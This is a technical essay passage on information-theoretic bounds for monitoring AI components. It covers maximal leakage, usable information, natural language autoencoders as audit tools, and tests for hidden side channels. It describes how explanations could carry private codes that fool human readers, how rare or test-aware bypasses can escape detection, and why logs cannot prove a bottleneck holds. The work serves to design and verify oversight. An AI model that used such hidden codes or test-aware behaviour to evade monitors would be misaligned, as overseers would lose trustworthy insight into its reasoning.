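If a designer has closed all of these paths, the message is the only link between the source and the component, and the designer has counted every bit it carries, including those in its timing. The output then carries no more information about X than the message does. But the designer usually wants more, such as assurance that the component can do little harm or that a person who reads the message will understand it, and a limit in bits doesn't provide either.

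The bound limits how many alternatives a message can distinguish, but not the consequences of each. One bit is enough to tell a component to release a payment or delete a database. In the shopping agent of Jacob and colleagues, an attacker's convincing fake review may still get a product a score of 10, which may determine what the agent buys.

### Averages and worst cases

Mutual information is also an average, so it can hide rare disclosures, as in Smith's example of the 80-bit string. For a more extreme case, suppose X is a random 1,000-bit key. On each use, one channel sends the whole key with probability 1/1,000 and a blank otherwise. Another always sends the first bit of the key. Both channels have a mutual information of 1 bit per use, but only the first can reveal the whole key.

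Issa and colleagues define a measure called maximal leakage that tells these channels apart. It is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the message can multiply the chance of guessing any property of X. They prove that it equals

L(X→B) = log₂ Σ_b max_x P(b|x),

where the maximum is over the values of X that can occur. For each message, one takes the source value most likely to produce it, then adds up these probabilities. The channel that always sends one bit has two messages, each certain for some keys, so its leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The other channel has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys to send, each with a probability of 1/1,000 when it is the true key, and its leakage is about 990 bits.

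Maximal leakage also obeys a data processing inequality, so a component's output leaks no more than the message it reads. Maximal leakage depends on which values of X are possible, but not on how probable they are. The guarantee still holds if the adversary can make several guesses or needs only an approximate answer.

Maximal leakage is never lower than mutual information and can be many times higher. If the component in the three-bit example receives the top bit with one error in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.85 bits. At an error rate of 49 per cent, they are 0.0003 and 0.029 bits, so the leakage is about 100 times the mutual information. This ratio grows without limit as the error rate approaches one half, so no fixed safety factor on mutual information would cover every channel.

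*Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) describes a family of measures with a parameter α, in which mutual information is the case α = 1 and maximal leakage is the limiting case. *Mutual Information Minimization for Side-Channel Attack Resistance via Optimal Noise Injection* (Woo, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information for a device whose power consumption reveals its secret key, on the grounds that maximal leakage becomes infinite for a continuous signal with Gaussian noise. That is true when the signal can be arbitrarily large, but maximal leakage is finite when the signal is bounded. If the signal stays between −3 and 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sum in the formula becomes an integral equal to 1 + 6/√(2π), so the leakage is 1.76 bits.

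A high maximal leakage does not mean that disclosure is likely. In the key example, a leakage of 990 bits raises the chance of guessing the key from 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 1 in 1,000. Issa and colleagues assume that the designer can accept a disclosure if it is rare enough. Whether it is rare enough depends on how often the channel runs. Over 1,000 independent uses with the same key, the channel has a 63 per cent chance of revealing it. A designer who cannot accept even a rare disclosure needs a limit on what each possible message can reveal, like the factor of eᶜ that DP-MemView guarantees for any transcript.

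### What one observed bit can unlock

Maximal leakage measures what an adversary can guess, but a component that acts on what it learns may have a much larger effect. Wentworth asked how much larger in *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?* In his set-up, a system receives a random goal G and takes an action Y. The outcome W depends on the action and on a fact B about the environment, which the system may or may not observe. The bits of optimization are the largest mutual information between goal and outcome, I(G;W), that the system can achieve. A system that can steer the outcome into any of eight states according to its goal achieves 3 bits.

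Let each variable be a single bit, with W equal to 1 exactly when Y and B differ. If the system cannot observe B, W is a fair coin whatever the system does, but if it can observe B, it can set W to either value. One bit of observation therefore adds one bit of optimization here. Wentworth conjectured that N bits of observation never add more than N bits of optimization.

He then found a counterexample, and credited a commenter's attempts with helping him reach it. The action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at a 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is 0. A system that doesn't know the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one that has seen it gets all million bits through, so 50 bits of observation have added a million bits of optimization.

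Wentworth guessed that each observed bit can roughly double the bits of optimization. A short argument shows that this is about right. Let C₁ be the most bits a system can achieve when it sees a k-bit fact B, and C₀ the most it can achieve without seeing B. Write C(b) for the most it can achieve when B has the value b. Then C₁ is at most the sum of P(b)C(b) over the 2ᵏ values of B, and so at most 2ᵏ times the largest term. A system that cannot see B can always act as if B had the value that gives this largest term. To someone who knew B, the outcome would then reveal at least that many bits about the goal, and not knowing B costs at most k bits. Therefore

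C₁ ≤ 2ᵏ(C₀ + k).

One observed bit can at most double the bits of optimization and add two. The gain can still be "arbitrarily many" bits, as dr s (2023) says in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*. With a one-bit password and a million-bit message, a system that guesses the password already gets about half a million bits through. Seeing the password adds another half million, and a longer message would add more. dr s points out that such gains are possible only if the world is already set up to allow them. This is little comfort to a designer, because computer systems are full of passwords, access tokens and approval codes.

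In this set-up, limiting what a component can do is more effective than limiting what it can see. Once B is known, the outcome depends on the goal only through the action, so I(G;W) is at most the logarithm of the number of possible actions, whatever the component has observed. A component that can only answer yes or no can exert at most one bit of optimization per answer, though the designer still has to make sure that neither answer is disastrous.

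### Readers with limited computing power

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader can break ordinary encryption, so an encrypted message may contain a great deal of information that nobody can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that depends on the reader. They describe a reader by a set V of prediction rules that it is able to use, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. Each rule f turns a message b into a probability f(x|b) for every value of X. The reader's remaining uncertainty is that of its best rule,

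H_V(X|B) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f(x|b)),

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the message brings:

I_V(B→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|B).

The set of rules V must let the reader ignore the message, so usable information is never negative on average. It can be negative in a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, because a message may lead the reader to a worse prediction than the reader would have made without it. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

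Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of text encrypted with RSA, where anyone may know the encryption key but only the recipient has the decryption key. The encrypted text and the plain text carry the same mutual information about the text's topic, but a program that classifies text by topic gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version and much more once someone has decrypted it.

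The same thing can happen at a bottleneck. Let the message in the three-bit example be two random bits that differ exactly when the top bit of X is 1. A reader that can only add up weighted inputs does no better with these bits than by guessing, so its usable information about the top bit is 0. The downstream component compares the two bits and outputs 1 if they differ. The same reader can now read the top bit from the output, although the mutual information with the top bit is 1 bit both before and after the comparison.

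Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses usable information to test datasets, says it is not a violation, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use. This seems right, because the theorem is about mutual information, and Xu and colleagues have shown that a different quantity does not obey it.

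A Substack post by lydianottingham also defends the theorem, arguing that information enters through the choice of processing step. One counterexample it disputes, by Pimentel and Cotterell, uses a step that subtracts the true mean of the distribution behind the data. An observer learns more from the result than from the data, but only because the step uses the mean, which the observer did not know. The mean is therefore a side input, which breaks the chain. What a model learned in training can enter in the same way, through its weights. The argument works less well for RSA. The public key determines the private key, so the private key gives no new information to a reader with unlimited computing power and only saves computation for everyone else.

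A limit on usable information applies only to the reader for whom it was calculated. An auditor with a weak classifier may find nothing in a message that a more capable component can fully decode, and that component can then pass on its result in a form anyone can use. The size bound holds for every reader, including future ones with better methods. If a reader's prediction of X before seeing the message is already as good as possible, its usable information can't exceed the mutual information, so the size bound also limits its usable information.

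Relying on a reader's limited computing power is especially risky when the secret is short. Xu and colleagues point out that cryptographers assume some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If a system sent such a function of a long random password, no realistic reader would recover the password. But if it sent the same function of the three-bit X, anyone could compute the function for all eight values and see which one matched.

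### Text that is informative but hard to trust

People who want to read a system's internal state have the opposite problem, because they need a person to be able to use the information in a message. Natural language autoencoders, in which a writer describes an activation in English and a reader rebuilds it from the text, are an attempt at this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to audit the company's models before release. The text is a real bottleneck because it has fewer than 500 tokens, or about 8,500 bits, while an activation in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 16 bits each.

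Denamganaï works out what the text can contain. Let A be a fact that a monitor wants to know, h the activation and Z the text that explains it. The writer sees nothing but the activation, so A → h → Z is a Markov chain. If the conversation T settles the fact, such as whether the user asked about trademarks, and the model's weights are independent of the conversation, then

I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;h) ≤ I(A;T) = H(A).

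A monitor that has read the conversation and has enough computing power learns nothing more about such facts from the explanation. But for facts that depend on weights the monitor doesn't know, the explanation may add information that the conversation lacks. The explanation of one activation also doesn't limit what information the model's later layers can use.

The inequality does not show whether a person can understand the text. Training rewards the two models for rebuilding the activation, which, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, does not require readable text. In some early runs, the writer produced garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers now start by training both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude and penalize the writer for straying too far from its starting point.

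Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee readability. Take any rule σ that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be undone, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Apply the rule to everything the writer produces, and let the reader undo it before rebuilding the activation. The new pair computes

(reader ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ writer) = reader ∘ writer,

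which is exactly what the old pair computed, so every reconstruction score stays the same. A person who takes the new text at face value believes that the model is thinking about a mouse when it is thinking about a rabbit. Mutual information can't detect the change either. Anyone who knows the rule can recover each text from its replacement, so the two carry the same information about everything.

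The proof shows what is possible, not what training tends to produce, and Denamganaï allows that the two qualities may go together in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reader does not depend much on exact wording. These changes would not expose a code that swaps the meanings of words, however, because the French word for "mouse" still means mouse. They also ran an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to describe a mouse instead and had the reader convert both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. At least for these words, the reader seems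 to use the ordinary meaning.

Other evidence suggests that good reconstruction can coexist with mostly false text. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, one pair started from deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations, compared with 70 per cent for a pair that started from normal summaries. Only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the input text were true, against 7.6 per cent for the normal pair, whose share had fallen from 21 per cent at the start of training. The post suggests that a few correct details, such as the last word of the input, may be enough for good reconstruction, or that the false claims may vary with the input in a pattern that the reader learns.

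In another run, every initial summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps. Because it never varied, it gave the reader no information about the activation and took up space in a text of limited length. A false claim that varies with the activation helps the reader reconstruct the activation, so training for reconstruction creates no pressure to remove the claim.

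### Telling true accounts from close rivals

Denamganaï's test for private codes also measured how much the explanations help monitors tell true statements from false ones. It used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of aspects of each conversation, such as the topic or what the user did. It then wrote as many as eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The monitors had to rank the true account above the false ones.

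Some rival accounts are easy to reject without any evidence, so each monitor also did the task with evidence from the wrong conversation as a baseline. The gain is the improvement over this baseline with the right evidence, divided by the improvement a perfect score would give. The table gives the gains for Qwen2.5-7B with the true account in its original wording and after rewording. Rewording removes any advantage from recognizing the original phrases.

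| Monitor and its evidence | Gain, original wording | Gain, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, conversation | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge, explanation | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The autoencoder's own reader, explanation | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear classifier, activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

For Gemma, the judge gained about 25 per cent from the explanations, still only a quarter of what it gained from the conversations. The two gains below 5 per cent in the table are too small to distinguish from zero. The scores with the conversation are near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading the same conversation. But a much smaller model that checks whether one text implies another also gained 63 per cent from the conversation, so the details were not hard to find there.

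The explanations were much better at showing which conversation they came from. When the false accounts described other conversations, the judge ranked the true one above 86 per cent of them, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This fits the advice of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to read explanations for their themes and distrust specific details. Reading them this way has helped with real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian long before it replied. This led the auditors to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

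The ranking test doesn't show where the missing details were lost. The linear classifier did poorly too, so the single activation may not have held them in an accessible form. In Denamganaï's other test, which measured how well a hint's influence on a model's answer could be detected, the activations did hold the relevant information accessibly. Given one case where a hint in the prompt had caused the answer and one where it had not, a linear classifier reading the activations ranked them correctly 72 to 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87 per cent for Gemma, depending on the question set. None of the explanations for either model mentioned a hint, and no monitor that read them gained more than 8 per cent.

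## Testing whether the chain holds

No experiment can confirm that I(X;Y|B) is exactly zero, but a small value is often good enough. The output's information about X can exceed the measured bound by at most I(X;Y|B), so a leak of 0.01 bits per run leaves most guarantees nearly intact. But this figure is an average, so 0.01 bits could also mean that one run in 100,000 reveals a 1,000-bit key. A test therefore has to limit both the average leak and how often information gets around the bottleneck.

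### Swapping the source and the message

The most direct test makes the source and the message disagree, which never happens in normal use, and checks which of them the output follows. A source swap holds B fixed and changes X:

1. Run the system on a source x, and record the message b and the output y.
2. Return the downstream component to its state before the run, including its random seed.
3. Run the upstream component on another source x′, but deliver b in place of its new message. Let everything else it does, such as writing files or taking longer to reply, go ahead as usual.
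4. Compare the new output with y, and repeat with many sources and messages.

If the output depends on the source only through the message, swapping x for x′ while the message stays the same will not change the output's distribution. Suppose that in the three-bit example a skip connection carries the parity of X. Changing 101 to 100 while the message stays at 1 changes the parity, and so changes the component's guess. Changing 101 to 110 leaves the parity the same and does not reveal the skip connection, so the tester needs to try many different swaps.

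Source swaps can expose skip connections, shared context, state kept in the environment, and content the designer forgot to count. For example, if the designer counts only a rounded concept score, the tester holds the rounded score fixed and takes the remaining decimals from x′. When the downstream component is a language model, the tester can compare the probability it gives to the same answer under x and x′, which shows changes too small to alter a sampled answer.

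*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) provides a theory for this kind of test. It defines the strength of a causal arrow by cutting the arrow and feeding the open end independent values from the source's usual distribution. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's original distribution and its distribution after the cut. For an arrow from X to Y that bypasses the bottleneck B, the strength is at least I(X;Y|B), provided that X and Y have no hidden common cause. If the arrow is weak, then, little information leaks around the bottleneck. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score applies the same idea to concept models.

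A message swap holds X fixed and changes B, as the corruption tests on chains of thought do. If the output stays the same whatever the message, the component is not using the message, and anything it reveals about X comes from elsewhere. Three particular replacements are useful:

- **A blank message.** A component that still produces the secret already had it, perhaps in its weights.
- **A message from another run on the same source, with a different seed.** If the components share a random key, the component will decode this message wrongly. For example, suppose the top bit is 1 and the key was 0 in the earlier run, so the encoder sent 1. A component whose key is now 1 flips that message and outputs 0.
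- **A reworded message that means the same to a person.** If the output changes, the wording may carry a private code.

Source swaps miss all three problems, because the stored secret, the key and the code stay the same when the tester changes the source.

Source swaps can also miss paths they are meant to find. If the upstream component writes a file that the downstream component reads only in its next session, the output of the current session doesn't change, and resetting the system for the next trial deletes the file. Each trial has to run for as many sessions as the component would have in real use.

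If the components rarely use a code, most trials will show no sign of it. Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents used their shared store in only 1 of 50 runs under one prompt. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 20 trials would see no use of the store about two thirds of the time.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a bypass operates in one run in 1,000, and a trial always detects it when it operates. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is 0.999ⁿ. For this to be at most 5 per cent,

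n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2,

so the tester needs 2,995 clean trials, or about 3,000, to rule out such a bypass with 95 per cent confidence. In general, ruling out a rate of p takes about 3/p clean trials. Running 1,000 trials to look for a one-in-1,000 event is a natural mistake, but they would miss it 37 per cent of the time. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, use a general version of this fact: N samples miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time.

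If a trial detects an active bypass only half the time, the required number of trials doubles to about 6,000. A tester can estimate the detection rate by planting a bypass and counting how many trials detect it.

Clean trials also give a limit in bits. Let p be the share of source swaps that change the output, with x′ drawn at random and the seed restored, and let m be the number of bits the output has room for. If the component's seed has no connection with the source or the message, Fano's inequality gives

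I(X;Y|B) ≤ h(p) + p·m,

where h(p) is again the entropy of an event with probability p. At p = 0.001, a yes-or-no answer can leak at most 0.012 bits per run. A text of 1,000 tokens, with room for more than 16,000 bits, can still leak about 17 bits on average, because one text in 1,000 might consist entirely of secrets.

The calculation assumes that the bypass is as likely to operate in a test as in real use. If it operates only after a certain date, or only when a model classifies its input as real use, no number of trials will find it.

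### Why passive data cannot settle the matter

Many designers have only logs of ordinary runs, in which the source and the message vary together. Suppose 010 and 101 are the only sources that occur. The top bit then identifies X, so I(X;Y|B) is zero in the logs even if the component reads X directly and ignores the message. The measured bound would still hold, but anyone who treated the message as the component's reasoning would be mistaken. Swapping the source in a single run could reveal the error.

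Even when the logs contain plenty of variety, no statistical test is reliable without further assumptions. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove this for real-valued messages. They consider variables X, Y and B that have a joint probability density. If a test raises a false alarm with probability at most α under every such distribution for which the chain holds, it detects any broken chain with probability at most α. With α at 5 per cent, a tester would do as well by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random one time in twenty. The theorem holds for every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

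A real-valued message B can encode all of X in its far decimals. X → B → Y is then a Markov chain, because B determines X. No finite sample can reliably distinguish this system from one in which X reaches Y by a path that bypasses B and the far decimals carry no information. A test that keeps false alarms low on the first system will therefore fail to detect the second.

The result applies only when the message is continuous and the test must be valid for every possible chain. Shah and Peters note that it does not apply if B is discrete, since one can then test for independence separately within each value of B. It also does not apply if the tester knows the distribution of X given B. Source swaps meet this condition because the tester chooses x′ at random after fixing b. One can also avoid the result by assuming that the distribution of X and Y changes smoothly with B, but this assumption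 excludes the kind of code a safety test should look for.

Most practical tests have a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. For each distribution, the false-alarm rate will eventually settle at α or below, but the guarantee doesn't specify how much data this takes. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that this weaker guarantee doesn't solve the problem either. For any such test and any margin ε, there is a broken chain that the test detects with a long-run probability of at most α + ε. The result is less severe than that of Shah and Peters, because Sutherland also constructs a test that does better than chance against every broken chain and eventually detects any dependence above a chosen threshold. A designer still cannot know whether the logs are long enough for these long-run guarantees to apply.

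He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, find that the hidden-code argument does not seem to explain why popular tests so often fail on real data. In the kernel-based test they study, a major cause of false alarms is error in estimating how the variables depend on the conditioning variable, which here is the message. Detecting real dependence requires choosing well which messages to treat as similar, but doing so also tends to increase false alarms.

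Digital messages are discrete, so in principle logs can be enough, but the number of runs required is enormous. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, study how many samples it takes to tell I(X;Y|B) = 0 from a leak of at least a given size. With the size of the leak and the numbers of sources and outputs fixed, the requirement in the worst case grows roughly as

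(number of possible messages)^(6/7).

Each additional bit in the message therefore multiplies the number of samples by about 1.8. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formula gives about 145,000 samples for a 20-bit message and 6 × 10²⁵ for a 100-bit message (only six tokens of text). The main obstacle is that the tester must see the same message more than once to compare outcomes under different sources, and long messages almost never repeat. In a source swap, the tester can replay one message as often as needed.

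### Why a low estimate is not an upper bound

Instead of testing for zero, a designer might estimate the amount of information and report a low number. McAllester and Stratos prove a limit on what such estimates can guarantee. Take any method that turns N independent samples of two variables into a lower bound on their mutual information, and suppose the bound is correct at least 99 per cent of the time for every possible distribution. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 0.96 the method returns no more than

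2 ln N + 5 nats.

For a million samples the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits, even if the true figure is thousands of bits. The reason is again a lack of repeats. If a variable has many more than N² values of similar probability, a sample of N will probably contain no value twice. The sample will look the same whether the variable has a few times N² values or infinitely many, so a cautious method cannot rule out the smaller number. The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution.

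The estimator that *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* uses as a training reward has a much lower ceiling. It compares an answer's probability given its own reasoning with its average probability across 16 reasoning texts. Those texts include the answer's own reasoning, so the average is at least one sixteenth of the first probability, which limits the estimate to log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

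Suppose each reasoning text contains a different random 1,000-bit key, which the answer repeats. The answer has probability 1 given its own reasoning and 0 given the other 15, so the average is 1/16. The estimate is therefore 4 bits, the maximum for a group of 16 texts, while the true information is 1,000 bits. Raising the maximum to 20 bits would take a group of about a million texts, and raising it to 1,000 bits would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts.

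The expected value of the estimate also never exceeds the true information, so a high estimate is evidence of a large flow, but a low one does not rule out any larger amount. The BigMath model trained only on the task reward finished with an average estimate of −0.116 nats, although mutual information is never negative. One likely cause is that the method divides each estimate by the length of the answer, which gives short answers more weight.

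This estimator measures the information about the output that the reasoning provides beyond the prompt, I(B;Y|X), not the information that leaks from the prompt to the output around the reasoning. A designer could adapt it to measure the leak by holding the reasoning fixed and comparing 16 prompts, but the estimate still could not exceed 4 bits.

Upper bounds are possible with more knowledge. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, explain that if the designer knows the probability of each message given each source, then for any reference distribution q over messages,

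I(X;B) ≤ average over x of D(P(B|x) ‖ q(B)).

An encoder that adds noise of a known size meets this condition, and so does a language model whose token probabilities are available. Poole and colleagues also show that leaving the matching pair out of the average turns a group estimate from a lower bound into an upper bound. In the example of the keys, however, the remaining 15 probabilities are all zero, so the upper bound is infinite. Together, the two estimates show only that the information is at least 4 bits.

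Even a valid upper bound on I(X;B) covers only the message. I(X;B) is also an average, and estimating it from samples introduces error because the sample may miss a rare message that reveals a great deal.

### Securing the premises by construction

A designer can avoid much of this uncertainty by building the system so that a premise has to hold. The table lists five ways to do so.

| Measure | What it secures | Cost |
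|---|---|---|
| Separate processes with no shared files, prompts or logs | Premise 1: nothing but B brings information about X to the component | The component loses context that might improve its answers |
| Fresh memory for every run | Premise 1 from one run to the next | The component repeats work and cannot learn from earlier runs |
| Independent seeds | Premise 2: no shared key helps to decode B | The same behaviour may need longer messages, and exact reruns need a record of both seeds |
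| A separately trained reader | Premise 2: no private code from joint training; also premise 5 if the reader's weights stay frozen | A second training process, and often less accurate reading |
| A counted message budget | Premises 3 and 4: the count covers everything that crosses, over a known number of uses | Fixed formats and reply times add delay, and the system must stop when the budget runs out |

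Deleting the question, as in Markovian training, gives the same kind of guarantee as Debot and Marra's bottleneck mode, and both can reduce accuracy.

These measures cover cases that no tester thought to try, including rare codes and models that behave differently under test. But they must be implemented correctly. Two seeds may come from the same clock, and two processes on one machine can signal to each other through its load. A separately trained reader may share part of a code with the writer if both learned from similar text. Source and message swaps are a good way to look for such mistakes, and a single clear failure shows that the construction is faulty.

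The size bound holds even with shared keys and private codes. A designer who relies on it therefore needs only three of the five measures (separate processes, fresh memory and a counted budget), provided that the seeds and weights contain nothing about X. A designer who relies on the measured bound, or who wants people to be able to read the message, also needs independent seeds and a separately trained reader.
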